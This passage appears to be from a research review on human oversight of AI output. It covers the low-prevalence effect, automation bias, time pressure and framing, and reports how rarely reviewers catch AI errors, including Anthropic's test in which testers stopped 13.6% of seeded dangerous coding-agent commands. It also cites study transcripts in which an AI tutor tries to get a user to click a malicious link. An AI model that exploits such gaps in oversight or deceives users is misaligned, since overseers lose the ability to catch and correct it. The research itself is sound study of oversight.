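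Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for targets that were either rare (in 1% to 30% of cases) or present in about half of cases. When targets were rare, people's criterion (how much evidence they needed before reporting a target) rose by an average of 1.8 standard deviations, a very large effect, but their sensitivity (how well they could tell targets from non-targets) barely changed. Professional searchers, such as radiologists and airport screeners, did not differ reliably from novices.

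The true shift may be somewhat smaller. Small studies reported bigger shifts than large ones, which can happen when journals prefer striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could get usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their conditions. Even so, the direction of the effect is among the best-supported findings in this field.

Feedback makes the shift larger. When people learn after every case whether they were right, they mostly hear that they were right to report nothing, which teaches them how rare the targets are. Without feedback, the effect is weaker and in some tasks disappears or reverses. For example, people sorting items into categories may start to count borderline items as members of a category once clear members become rare. A physician who seldom learns how cases turned out might therefore shift less than a participant in a typical laboratory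 study.

Even so, there is evidence of the effect in real clinical work. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* compared how clinicians read the same cases for breast cancer in two settings. Half of the cases contained cancer in a laboratory session, and 1% did in what the clinicians took to be their ordinary work. They missed cancers in the ordinary work that they found in the laboratory. The settings differed in other ways too, but one would expect clinicians to be more careful with patients they believed were real.

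Adding more people does not always reduce misses, because rarity makes everyone more likely to miss targets. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) examined people who label cases to train AI systems. Pooling several people's judgments usually reduced misses. But in one study with targets in 10% of cases, individuals missed more than half of the targets, and pooling more judgments did not reduce the miss rate. This can happen with majority voting, because if three people each independently miss 55% of targets, the group misses 57%.

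### Are rare AI errors harder to catch?

In all of these studies, people searched for the target themselves. Someone who reviews AI output is looking for the AI's errors, which might be easier or harder to notice than a tumour or a weapon. Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making*, tested this directly. Online participants looked at images of ten letter-like shapes and decided whether any was a perfect T. A simulated AI system drew a box around the shape it identified as a T, if it found one.

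In one experiment, with 208 people in the analysis, the system's accuracy ranged from 50% to 95% across groups. Every group saw a T in 60% of the images, so only the frequency of the system's errors differed. Some errors were false alarms, in which the box surrounded the wrong shape and no T was present. These should have been easy to catch, because participants only had to look inside the box. Participants caught 97% of false alarms when the system was 80% accurate and 89% when it was 90% accurate. Those with the 95% accurate system caught significantly fewer than those with the 50% accurate one.

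Ts that the system had missed were much harder to catch. Participants with the 80% accurate system found 67% of them, and those with the 90% accurate system found 52%. A separate group that worked without AI found about 74% of the Ts. But each person with the 90% accurate system saw only four of these misses, and results varied widely between people.

Matzen and colleagues' later experiments had less clear results. In one with 587 participants, groups whose system made only false alarms caught 78%, 74% and 64% of them at 70%, 80% and 90% accuracy. Groups whose system made only misses caught 48%, 43% and 37% of the missed Ts. The pattern fits the low-prevalence effect, but the overall effect of accuracy could have been due to chance. In another experiment, 300 participants caught fewer false alarms when the system was 70% accurate than when it was more accurate, which is the opposite of the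 prediction.

These experiments might understate the effect. Participants earned a flat $2 however well they did, and many in the later experiments overlooked errors at every level of accuracy, which left less room for a decline. They also got no feedback, and feedback strengthens the low-prevalence effect in ordinary search. For now, the effect is well established for people searching images but only suggested for people reviewing AI output.

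How many errors reviewers catch may depend on how accurate they believe the system is, as well as on how often it errs. Among participants whose system was right half the time, those who overestimated its accuracy caught 67% of its errors, while those who estimated it correctly caught 85%. Overconfidence in the system may have led the first group to search less. The effect could also run the other way, since people who miss a system's errors will think it more accurate.

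### When accuracy drops suddenly

A reviewer who has got used to an accurate system may be poorly prepared when it deteriorates. Chong, Zhang and colleagues studied this with chess puzzles in *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (2022), and they describe the full procedure in *Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (2023). Each of 100 players solved 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, they chose a move, saw an AI suggestion, and made a final move. They learned whether this move was advantageous, and rated their confidence in the AI and in themselves.

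A good suggestion was the best move available, and a bad one was the seventh best, which always left the player at a disadvantage. For 50 players, 80% of the suggestions were good in the first 20 puzzles and 20% in the last ten. The other 50 players got the less accurate suggestions first.

Liu reanalysed this experiment too. Among players whose AI got worse, 69.6% of final moves were good in puzzles 11 to 20. The share fell to 20.8% in the five puzzles after the change and rose to 32.8% in the last five. The moves that players chose before seeing a suggestion showed no comparable drop. Tiredness or harder puzzles should have affected those moves too, so the drop came from how players responded to the advice.

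Liu summarises such episodes with a score for loss and recovery, which works as follows:

1. Divide performance in each later stretch by performance before the change. Here that gives 0.208 ÷ 0.696 = 0.30 and 0.328 ÷ 0.696 = 0.47.
2. Subtract each result from 1 to get the shortfall, here 0.70 and 0.53. If performance has improved, the shortfall counts as zero.
3. Average the shortfalls and subtract the average from 1.

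The chess players score 0.385, with a plausible range from 0.32 to 0.46. A score of 1 would mean they lost nothing. The score reflects both the depth and the length of a loss, so a player who recovers at once scores higher than one who never recovers.

However, the score combines two kinds of loss. Players who ignored the AI completely after puzzle 20 would have avoided its bad moves but also lost the help of its good ones, so they would probably still have scored below 1. For the same reason, it is hard to interpret Liu's finding that only 8.3% of the 48 players with a usable baseline got back to 90% of their earlier performance. They had reached that earlier level with a good assistant and had only ten puzzles to recover without one.

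The slow recovery is still surprising, because players received feedback after every move. Chong and colleagues' explanation is that players' confidence in themselves, not in the AI, determined whether they accepted a suggestion, and that players often blamed themselves when a move turned out badly. If a player follows a bad suggestion and concludes from the feedback that they are poor at chess, they have even more reason to follow the next one.

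The same thing may happen to doctors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They told participants that the AI system had been 96% accurate in validation. In the experiment, it was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the second ten, 50% of the third ten, and none of the last ten. The researchers also paired each of the last ten sounds with the picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

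Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten heart sound recordings to 58% on the last ten. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so participants caught 58% of those errors. Half of the participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, and these first answers did not become less accurate. These participants could still judge the heart sounds, but some changed correct answers when the AI disagreed.

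In the last ten recordings, participants who committed to an answer before seeing the AI's were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer from the start. Among those who answered first, confidence in their own initial answers dropped sooner than trust in the AI, which resembles the self-blame among the chess players. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had got worse. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

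### Reliance can change while trust stays the same

People may adjust their behaviour without reporting any change in attitude. Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024), in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, asked people whether an image contained more blue or orange squares, when the split was 51 to 49. Participants answered, saw an automated aid's recommendation, and answered again. Over 300 images, the aid's accuracy rose in steps from 50% to 100% for one group and fell from 100% to 50% for the other. The analysis covered 80 people.

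Reliance was measured as how often participants switched their answers when the aid disagreed with them. In one group it rose by about two percentage points with each step up in the aid's accuracy, and in the other it fell by about three with each step down. Neither trend was statistically significant alone, but the difference between them was. Participants also rated their trust in the aid every ten images, and those ratings did not change reliably in either group.

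People could track the aid's accuracy without feedback by noticing how often its answers differ from their own. Someone who is right 70% of the time will disagree with a perfect aid on 30% of images and with a coin-flipping aid on 50%.

Participants may also have learned nothing about the aid. Someone who disagrees with a perfect aid is always wrong and probably found the image hard to judge, whereas someone who disagrees with a poor aid is often right and fairly sure of it. People who switch to the aid's answer whenever they feel unsure would therefore switch more often with the better aid, even if their opinion of it never changed. That would explain why reliance changed but trust did not.

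Whatever the cause, the adjustment was small. When the aid's accuracy changed by 50 points, switching changed by only about 10 to 15 points. *Transparent systems, opaque results* likewise describes a general finding that people depend more on automation as it becomes more reliable, but by less than the improvement warrants. This complicates the usual account of complacency, because the same person can rely too little on a system that is nearly always right and still miss most of its rare errors.

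### Approving a coding agent's actions

The largest set of figures on how people review AI actions comes from Anthropic, which used them to justify a change to its product Claude Code. Claude Code is a coding agent, an AI program that writes and runs code on a user's behalf. In its manual mode, it asks for permission before taking certain actions. In August 2026, Anthropic presented the figures in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), which announced that an automatic check would replace most of these requests for many customers.

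Users approved 97% of permission prompts, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many people click through without reading. But this doesn't follow from the approval rate alone, because most of the actions were probably harmless and a careful reviewer would have approved them too. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes, so they are capable of objecting. However, they may reject a plan simply because they prefer a different approach, while most permission prompts concern routine steps.

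In a more informative, controlled test, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and the testers knew only that they were in a coding study. During each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Testers stopped 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the automatic check blocked 937 (89%). Testers stopped only six that the check would have allowed, so adding their review would have raised the total from 937 to 943.

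Testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more earlier prompts. This looks like the decline that research on complacency predicts, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures describe different people. Testers who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who approved everything quickly from the start. Anthropic doesn't say how many testers were in each group, so the 5% could represent a handful of people.

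The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so they had little to lose by approving a bad command. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which might have made them more careful. Anthropic does not report how often they rejected harmless prompts, so we can't calculate their sensitivity or their criterion. Still, a catch rate of 13.6% is so low that these uncertainties would have to be very large for human approval to look like a strong safeguard.

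Many users had already decided not to review at all. By June 2026, about half of command-line Claude Code users had written rules that approve some commands automatically. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts switched off.

### Fatigue, expectation or saved effort

Three things could explain why reviewers catch fewer errors as a session goes on. Reviewers may get tired and become worse at telling wrong output from right. They may learn to expect correct output and need more evidence before objecting, even if they look just as hard. Or they may sensibly decide that checking is not worth the time and effort, and stop looking.

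The explanations overlap, since someone who expects few errors also has less reason to spend time looking for them. But they make different predictions:

| Change in the situation | Fatigue | Learned expectation | Saved effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer takes a break | Catch rate recovers | Little change | Little change |
| The reviewer sees several errors in a row | Little change | Criterion falls | Checking increases |
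| A missed error becomes more costly to the reviewer | Little change | Criterion may fall | Checking increases at once |
| The reviewer has no other work to do | May help a little | Little change | Checking increases |

Fatigue cannot explain most of the results. In Holland and colleagues' experiment, both groups judged the same number of images, but their reliance changed in different directions. Matzen and colleagues' groups also did equally long tasks. In the chess and heart-sound experiments, people's unaided answers did not get worse.

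Expectation clearly affects visual search. Caruso and colleagues describe studies in which a brief period when targets were common, with feedback, made people more willing to report targets once they became rare again. False feedback that exaggerated how many targets people had missed had a similar effect. Seeded errors rely on much the same idea, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests a version of it with inserted targets.

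But searchers also have a threshold for giving up, which determines how long they look before deciding nothing is there. Someone who stops looking sooner will miss targets whatever their criterion is. Judging by its title, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* found that motivation helps as well as false feedback, so expectation is probably not the only cause.

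Saving effort best explains why participants in the 1993 experiment missed failures only when they had other tasks. It also fits Matzen and colleagues' finding that people responded faster when the AI was more accurate and then overlooked false alarms they would have caught by glancing inside the box. It is also the obvious reason some users switch off permission prompts altogether.

Saving effort can be reasonable. Suppose a check takes one minute and an undetected error takes 50 minutes to repair. Checking saves time only if more than one output in 50 is wrong, so someone who cared only about their own time should check everything above that error rate and nothing below it. This becomes a problem when a missed error harms somebody else, such as a patient.

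*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested predictions of this kind on an AI reviewer, not on people. The reviewer, a Claude model, reviewed AI drafts and could look up individual lines of a company's financial statement. When the researchers told it the true error rate, it checked more at higher rates. In nearly every review it checked either nothing or everything, and it switched near the error rate at which checking became worthwhile. It corrected the wrong figure in all 20 cases where it looked up a line that exposed one, so the errors that got through were ones it had not looked up.

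That test shows how averages can mislead, though it doesn't show how people behave. Across all the reviews, checking rose smoothly with the error rate, but no single review followed that curve. The fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers could hide a similar pattern. Each tester might have become slightly less careful with every prompt, or more and more testers might have stopped reading altogether.

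A better version of the coding test could separate these possibilities. Each tester would see several dangerous commands at random points in a session, so that researchers could compare each person's early and late results. The researchers would record how long testers looked at each prompt and how often they rejected harmless ones. Some testers would take a break halfway through, and others would earn a bonus for each dangerous command they stopped. If the break restored the catch rate, fatigue would be the likely cause. If the bonus restored it and testers spent longer on each prompt, they had probably been saving effort. If testers kept reading as carefully but rejected fewer of both the dangerous and the harmless prompts, they had probably learned to expect that nothing would be wrong.

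## How task difficulty, time pressure and effort change reliance

Even a physician who hasn't grown careless can miss one of the software's errors if the tracing is too hard to read, checking the printout takes more work than it seems worth, or a full waiting room leaves only a few seconds for each patient. People call all three "difficulty", but each affects the catch rate differently.

### Hard to judge, hard to check, or short of time

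A case is hard to judge if the reviewer would often get it wrong without AI. An AI's answer is hard to check if finding out whether it is right takes a lot of work. Often both are true, but not always. Planning a cheap route through 20 cities is hard, yet anyone can add up the fares for a proposed route and compare the total with the budget. A reader may understand every sentence in a summary of a 300-page report and still need hours to find out what the summary left out. Time and energy depend on the reviewer's situation, and a shortage of either can lead to mistakes even on easy cases.

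Some arithmetic shows why this matters:

catch rate = *b* × *k* + (1 − *b*) × *r*

All the terms refer to cases where the AI is wrong. The term *b* is the share of these cases that the reviewer judges correctly before seeing the AI's answer. The term *k* is how often the reviewer then keeps a correct first answer (relative self-reliance), and *r* is how often a reviewer with a wrong first answer still ends up with the right one. The table starts with the invented physician from the earlier 100-tracing example, who had an *r* of one in eight, and changes one quantity at a time.

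| Situation | Right before seeing the AI's answer (*b*) | Keeps a correct answer (*k*) | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tracings | 60% | 75% | 50% |
| Harder tracings | 30% | 75% | 31% |
| Ordinary tracings, but checking is costly or time is short | 60% | 50% | 35% |

The catch rate falls to 31% on harder tracings, even though the physician is just as willing to stand by a correct reading. When checking takes more time or effort, the catch rate falls to 35%, even though the physician reads tracings just as accurately. In practice, time pressure probably lowers both *b* and *k*.

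Relying more on the AI in hard cases can still be sensible if the AI is more accurate than the physician and the physician cannot tell good printouts from bad ones. The records will then contain fewer mistakes, even though the physician no longer catches any of the AI's errors.

### Cases where the AI has low confidence

Organisations often plan to send people the cases on which an AI is least confident. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, tested how much people help with such cases. They collected 1,886 questions on subjects ranging from long stories to expert science. For some questions, participants read a transcript in which an AI assistant might be deceiving its user and had to say whether its behaviour was suspicious. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, answered 68.9% of the test questions correctly, while the majority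 answer of several online workers was correct on 49.9%.

For the questions on which the model reported the least confidence, the researchers then showed new participants its two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. In a third arrangement, the model split each question into smaller questions and passed the low-confidence ones to people. The table gives the share of correct answers on the 122 low-confidence test questions.

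| Help given | Model's own answer right (46 questions) | Model's own answer wrong (76 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43.5% | 19.3% |
| Two suggested answers | 60.9% | 24.6% |
| Question split into smaller ones | 35.8% | 20.5% |

The suggestions raised accuracy by 17.4 percentage points when the model was right (p = 0.006). When it was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.213). Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, noting that participants adopted 77% of the model's correct suggestions and 61% of its incorrect ones.

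People working alone got 19.3% of the 76 questions right, and accuracy rose slightly when they had the suggestions. If the suggestions had talked many people out of correct answers, accuracy should have fallen. The low catch rate therefore mostly reflects how hard the questions were. When the model's main answer was wrong, 22% of those who adopted a suggestion were still right, presumably because the model's second answer was correct, compared with 28.9% of those who rejected the suggestions. The experiment does not firmly show that the suggestions helped more on one set of questions than on the other, since the plausible ranges for the two gains overlap (5.8 to 29.0 points and −2.2 to 12.7 points).

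A more serious problem for human oversight is that people rarely knew better than the model. The model was wrong and the majority of unaided people were right on only 8.9% of questions. The model was wrong on about 31% of questions overall, so even a perfect rule for choosing between its answer and the majority's would have corrected fewer than three in ten of its errors. No such rule was available, and on the deception transcripts the model's confidence did not indicate whether its answer was right. The participants were laypeople, and experts would probably have done better.

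Splitting the questions made each step easier, but it could also leave out what needed checking. In one transcript, an AI tutor tried to get a user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. The model turned this into ten questions about topics such as weeds and ground cover, with none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Every final answer this method produced on the deception transcripts was wrong.

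### Does complexity make people easier to mislead?

In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) varied task difficulty directly in the trip-planning experiment mentioned earlier. Participants had to find the best plan given factors such as budget, travel time and means of transport. The tasks had three levels of complexity and were either diagnostic, about a settled situation, or prognostic, about an uncertain future. The researchers reported that people relied on the AI more, and less appropriately, when tasks were complex and uncertain, but that their trust in it did not change.

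Liu found that people's first answers accounted for most of the variation in accuracy after wrong advice. After adjusting for first answers, the test statistic for the effect of complexity fell from 14.02 (p < 0.001) to 4.26 (p = 0.119). How much accuracy people lost after wrong advice did not clearly depend on complexity (p = 0.170) or on whether the task was diagnostic or prognostic (p = 1.000). In the formula above, complexity lowered *b*, but there is no clear evidence that it lowered *k*.

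Claims that difficulty causes over-reliance have the same problem if the researchers looked only at final answers. Raees and Papangelis observe that researchers often leave out task difficulty when they measure appropriate reliance, and report that people who lack expertise rely more on AI as tasks become more complex. That is plausible, but researchers need to compare people's final answers with their first answers to tell whether the AI persuaded them.

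Liu's reanalysis does not rule out that complexity has such an effect. When only 20% of first answers are right, accuracy cannot fall by more than 20 points. People who gave up a quarter of their correct answers would lose 5 points on such a task, but 17.5 points on one where 70% of first answers were right. People may therefore lose little accuracy on a complex task even if they are quite willing to abandon correct answers. Accuracy also stays the same when people replace their own wrong plan with the AI's wrong plan, even though they have relied on the AI. The experiment also had only about 43 people in each of its six versions, so it could have missed a moderate difference.

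Difficulty clearly lowers the catch rate because more reviewers start with a wrong answer. It is not yet known whether difficulty also makes them easier to persuade. Results from Pesenti and colleagues hint that it might, because the AI's early performance had an effect only on hard photographs, where people had less evidence of their own.

### Mistakes on easy tasks

Task difficulty could also affect reliance by changing what people conclude from the AI's mistakes. Current AI systems sometimes fail at tasks people find easy and succeed at tasks people find hard, which researchers call a "jagged frontier". A person who sees an AI fail at an easy task might reasonably wonder whether it will fail at other tasks too.

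Anthis and colleagues expected mistakes on easy tasks to deter people more than mistakes on hard ones. They had 577 adults in the United States watch an AI tool attempt ten diagrams and get one, three or five wrong. The tool failed on the simplest diagrams for some participants and on the most complex for others. Participants then bid, as described earlier, for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and earn 50 cents for each success.

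Average bids to use the tool were 27 cents after one error, 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. A risk-neutral participant who expected the same success rate to continue would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. People therefore lowered their bids by 6 cents when the errors alone would have justified 20. Participants had to write the tool's instructions themselves, so doubts about their own skill may explain why the bids were low, but probably not why they fell so little. Holland and colleagues saw a similarly weak adjustment in people judging coloured squares.

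Bids did not differ significantly by whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams, averaging 23 cents after easy-diagram errors and 25 cents after hard-diagram errors (p = 0.161). Errors on easy diagrams did more to lower people's ratings of how useful AI is to them (p = 0.036). In an exploratory analysis, people who rarely or never read or watched anything about AI also bid less after five errors on easy diagrams than after five on hard ones.

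An average bid is a poor test of whether people learned where the tool fails. Someone who noticed that it failed on complex diagrams should bid high on simple ones and low on complex ones, and someone who noticed the opposite should do the reverse. Because half of the later diagrams were simple and half were complex, both people could end up with the same average. For human oversight, it matters whether reviewers look harder at the kinds of case where the AI tends to fail, which these bids cannot show.

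### The cost of checking

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites research showing that people rely on an AI more when its output is costly to check. A simple rule explains why. Checking is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the AI is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the loss from missing it and *c* is the cost of the check. Suppose that 10% of answers are wrong, a missed error costs 50 minutes, and a check takes two minutes. If checks reveal 90% of errors, each one saves 4.5 minutes on average and is worth doing. If they reveal only 10%, each saves half a minute and is not. People may therefore skip checks on hard cases because they expect to learn nothing from them, and not only because the checks take longer.

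The rule also helps account for the mixed effects of explaining an AI's answers. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes earlier work in which explanations kept people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only when they made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting the AI. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) contrasts explanations, which may only make an answer feel complete, with cited sources, which make it easier to check. For the ECG software, a mark on the suspicious part of the tracing would act more like a source, because the physician could look there at once.

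Xu and colleagues came to a similar view after reading the questions in their experiment. On 24 questions, the suggestions appeared to help the majority reach the right answer. Ten of these were about long stories, where people knew what to look for once they had a suggested answer. On 15 questions, the majority was right without suggestions but wrong with them. Eight of these were factual questions that people could answer by searching the web, so the suggestions may have led them to skip the search. However, only a few people answered each question, and different people did so with and without suggestions, so some majorities would have changed by chance alone.

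Rejecting a suggestion can also take more effort than accepting it. In a study by Beck and colleagues, workers marked fewer suggestions incorrect when they had to supply the right value for each one they rejected.

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates users who can solve each task alone, accept an AI's answer, or check it. The over-reliance score rose from about 0.02 on the easiest tasks to 0.38 on the hardest. Because the users are simulated, this result is not evidence about how people behave. The model also assumes that harder tasks simultaneously make the AI less accurate, users less capable and checking more demanding, so the result cannot show which of these matters most.

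### Ten seconds per image

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 people in the United States. About three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time, but a great deal of output could still go unchecked. The paper also cites a survey in which office workers named lack of time as one thing that kept them from thinking critically at work.

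Rosbach and colleagues tested time pressure on 28 people who work with pathology samples, 25 of them pathologists. Each person estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate shown. In each round, half of the images had a ten-second time limit with a countdown.

The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the level needed for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, a person who had been correct alone was wrong along with the AI. This is the 7% automation bias rate quoted earlier.

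This happened in 19 cases with the countdown and 19 without it. But the resulting estimates were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points with the countdown, compared with 19.4 without it. Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure made automation bias more severe, though not more frequent.

The evidence for greater severity is weak. It comes from only 19 mistakes in each condition, and their sizes varied so much that a gap of 8.4 points could easily be chance. The AI may also not have caused some of the 38 reversals. A pathologist who estimates 28% one day might estimate 22% two weeks later without any advice, and no group repeated the task without AI to measure how often this happens.

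There is better evidence that the countdown increased reliance. On Rosbach and colleagues' scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its estimate), average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54 (p = 0.017). The added reliance does not seem to have done much harm overall. The table shows how far estimates were from the truth on average, in percentage points.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
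|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| With AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |

Pathologists using AI under time pressure did better than those working without AI and with plenty of time. Practice may explain part of the improvement, because everyone used the AI in the second round. Even so, the results show how relying more on AI can improve average accuracy while leaving people more exposed to the AI's worst errors.

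### Why other experiments on time pressure disagree

Older research on automation found the same increase in reliance. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure*, people looked for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those with less time depended on the aid more, which improved their performance when the aid was highly reliable. *Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* describes a likely reason. With plenty of time, people tended to ignore a highly reliable aid's recommendations and did worse than the aid alone, whereas under time pressure they tended to follow the recommendations and did at least as well as it.

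Other results suggest the opposite. Rosbach and colleagues cite experiments in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids* (Rieger and Manzey, 2022) as evidence that people rely less on automation when time is short. In these experiments, people searched X-rays of luggage under a tight or a looser time limit. Time pressure did not improve overall performance, and people working with the automated aid mostly did worse than the aid alone. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), a paper on emergency medicine, describes another experiment in which people were more likely to accept an AI's recommendation when they had more time.

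Some of the disagreement may come from when people see the advice. Someone who sees it before deciding can save time by accepting it, while someone who has already decided needs extra time to reconsider. This fits the experiment where people revising an initial decision accepted more advice when they had more time. It also fits the pathology experiment, where the AI's estimate was on the screen while people made theirs. But these experiments also differed in task and in how accurate the aid was, so this explanation is only a guess.

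It is unclear whether people under time pressure do better when they see the advice before or after making their own assessment. Rieger and Manzey concluded that an aid can reduce the damage from time pressure only if its advice comes after. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* describes an experiment in which giving the advice first made people faster under time pressure, with similar accuracy.

Time pressure can also make people worse at choosing when to follow advice. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, studied this with 302 online workers, who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine, saw an AI's verdict, and then judged again. The AI was right half the time. Participants saw its verdict alone, with highlighted words, or with an explanation written by ChatGPT. Everyone judged eight reviews under each of three payment schemes:

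- 50 cents for each correct answer.
- The same bonus, with a loss of 80 cents for each wrong answer.
- The same bonus, but only for correct answers within 30 seconds.

With the time limit, participants who saw highlighted words or written explanations switched to correct advice less often (lower relative AI reliance) and to wrong advice more often (lower relative self-reliance). Both changes were largest with written explanations. Haduong and Smith conclude that hurried participants relied more on the AI, but only the increase in switching to wrong advice fits that conclusion. The time limit seems to have made these participants worse at telling good advice from bad, whether or not they followed more of it overall.

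Participants also hurried more than they needed to. They took about 20 seconds per review with the 30-second limit and about 30 seconds without one. A visible clock may therefore affect even reviewers who have enough time to do the job.

### When more effort doesn't help

Raising the stakes should help if reviewers miss errors because checking isn't worth the effort, but the evidence is mixed. Raees and Papangelis report that people are less likely to over-rely on AI when a correct answer brings a large enough benefit. In two experiments, however, higher stakes made people work longer but did not make them better at catching errors.

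In Haduong and Smith's study, when participants could lose money for wrong answers, they spent 40% longer on their first answer and 10% longer on their final one. Their accuracy hardly changed, and those who saw no explanation or a written one became somewhat more likely to switch from a correct answer to wrong AI advice.

The other experiment found a lower catch rate. Johnson (2025), in *Raising the Stakes*, asked people to diagnose an invented bone disease in pictures of creatures made of blocks. A creature had the disease if it showed at least two of a set of symptoms. The 52 participants in the analysis judged 40 pictures alone and then again with an AI that was wrong on 12 of them. Johnson told one group that the disease was mild and offered them a £1.50 bonus. Johnson told the other group that it was life-threatening and offered them £4.50, which they risked losing if their accuracy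 fell below 90%.

The group with higher stakes spent longer on each picture when working with the AI, but let more of its errors through. The difference was small to moderate. Median relative self-reliance was also lower in that group (33% compared with 42%), although this narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.054).

In Johnson's study, people who took longer were considerably more likely to keep a correct answer against wrong advice when stakes were low, but taking longer made almost no difference when stakes were high. Johnson reports that participants with higher stakes deferred more to wrong advice the longer they deliberated, which is a stronger claim than these figures support. People also choose how long to spend, and probably spend longer when they are unsure, so these patterns cannot show the effect of making them slow down.

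The rule for when to check may explain why extra effort achieved so little. Raising the stakes increases *L*, the loss from missing an error, but doesn't change *d*, the chance that a check reveals the error. In the hotel-review task, people working alone are right only about 55% of the time, so rereading a review helps them little. Johnson suggests that participants found it hard to confirm their own diagnoses and deferred to the AI under pressure. Higher stakes would probably help more where a reviewer can verify the answer by opening a source or redoing a sum, but neither experiment tested such a task.

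## How labels, descriptions and the direction of an error change reliance

A hospital could print the same ECG reading under the heading "AI diagnosis" or under a cardiologist's name. If physicians accept it more readily under one label than the other, the label affects their reliance even though the advice is equally accurate. Psychologists call this kind of change in presentation "framing."

A heading that appears on every printout doesn't indicate which printouts are wrong. It may change how closely physicians look, or just make them more willing to object, so that they catch more errors but also reject more correct readings.

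Errors also have a direction. Software can miss a heart attack or report one that isn't there, and an examiner can give too few points or too many. A label might make reviewers more tolerant of errors in only one direction, and averaging over both directions would hide this.

### The same wrong mark from a colleague or an AI

Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, varied both the label and the direction of the error. They showed each of 1,339 schoolteachers in Greece one student's answers to an exercise in the teacher's own subject, with a list of which of the five answers were correct. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from either a colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then gave their own mark.

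In one version, four of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. In the other, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too lenient. The researchers measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one, so a teacher who left the 5 alone would be three points off in either version.

| Wrong mark | Average remaining error, colleague label | Average remaining error, AI label | Adjusted difference | Plausible range |
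|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 | +0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| Too lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 | −0.63 to 0.41 |

When the mark was too harsh, the remaining error was 22% larger under the AI label, after adjusting for teachers' subject, county and background. Without the adjustment, it was 0.20 points, or about 14%, larger. When the mark was too lenient, the label made no significant difference.

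These figures are average distances, so they don't show how many teachers caught the error. If every teacher had either corrected the harsh mark completely or left it alone, an extra 0.30 points would mean that ten more teachers in every 100 left it alone. But the average could also be the same if many teachers corrected the mark slightly less.

The direction of the error seems to have mattered more than the label. When the mark came from a colleague, teachers were 1.93 points off after a lenient mark and 1.38 points off after a harsh one, a gap of 0.55. Teachers may have been more reluctant to take points away than to add them. Some may also have thought a student with one correct answer deserved more than a 2 for effort.

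It is less certain that the AI label matters only for harsh marks, because the plausible range for lenient marks includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues report that the label's effect differed significantly between the two versions when they analysed them together. However, a rough calculation from the two published ranges puts that difference between −0.15 and 0.96 points, a range that includes zero.

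In the study's preregistration, *Understanding teacher perceptions of AI grading recommendations*, Goulas and Megalokonomou (2024) planned for 600 participants in two groups, one for each label. The public part of the entry does not mention harsh and lenient errors, but the researchers may have planned that comparison in the part that is not public.

### Why teachers left the AI's harsh marks

After marking, teachers rated the colleague or AI from −5 to +5 on five qualities, including ability, fairness and responsibility. They rated the AI less favourably than the colleague, whether the mark was harsh or lenient, and were slightly unwilling, on average, to let AI grade at all. Yet they left more of the AI's harsh error uncorrected than of the colleague's. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying that distrust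 did not make the teachers more vigilant.

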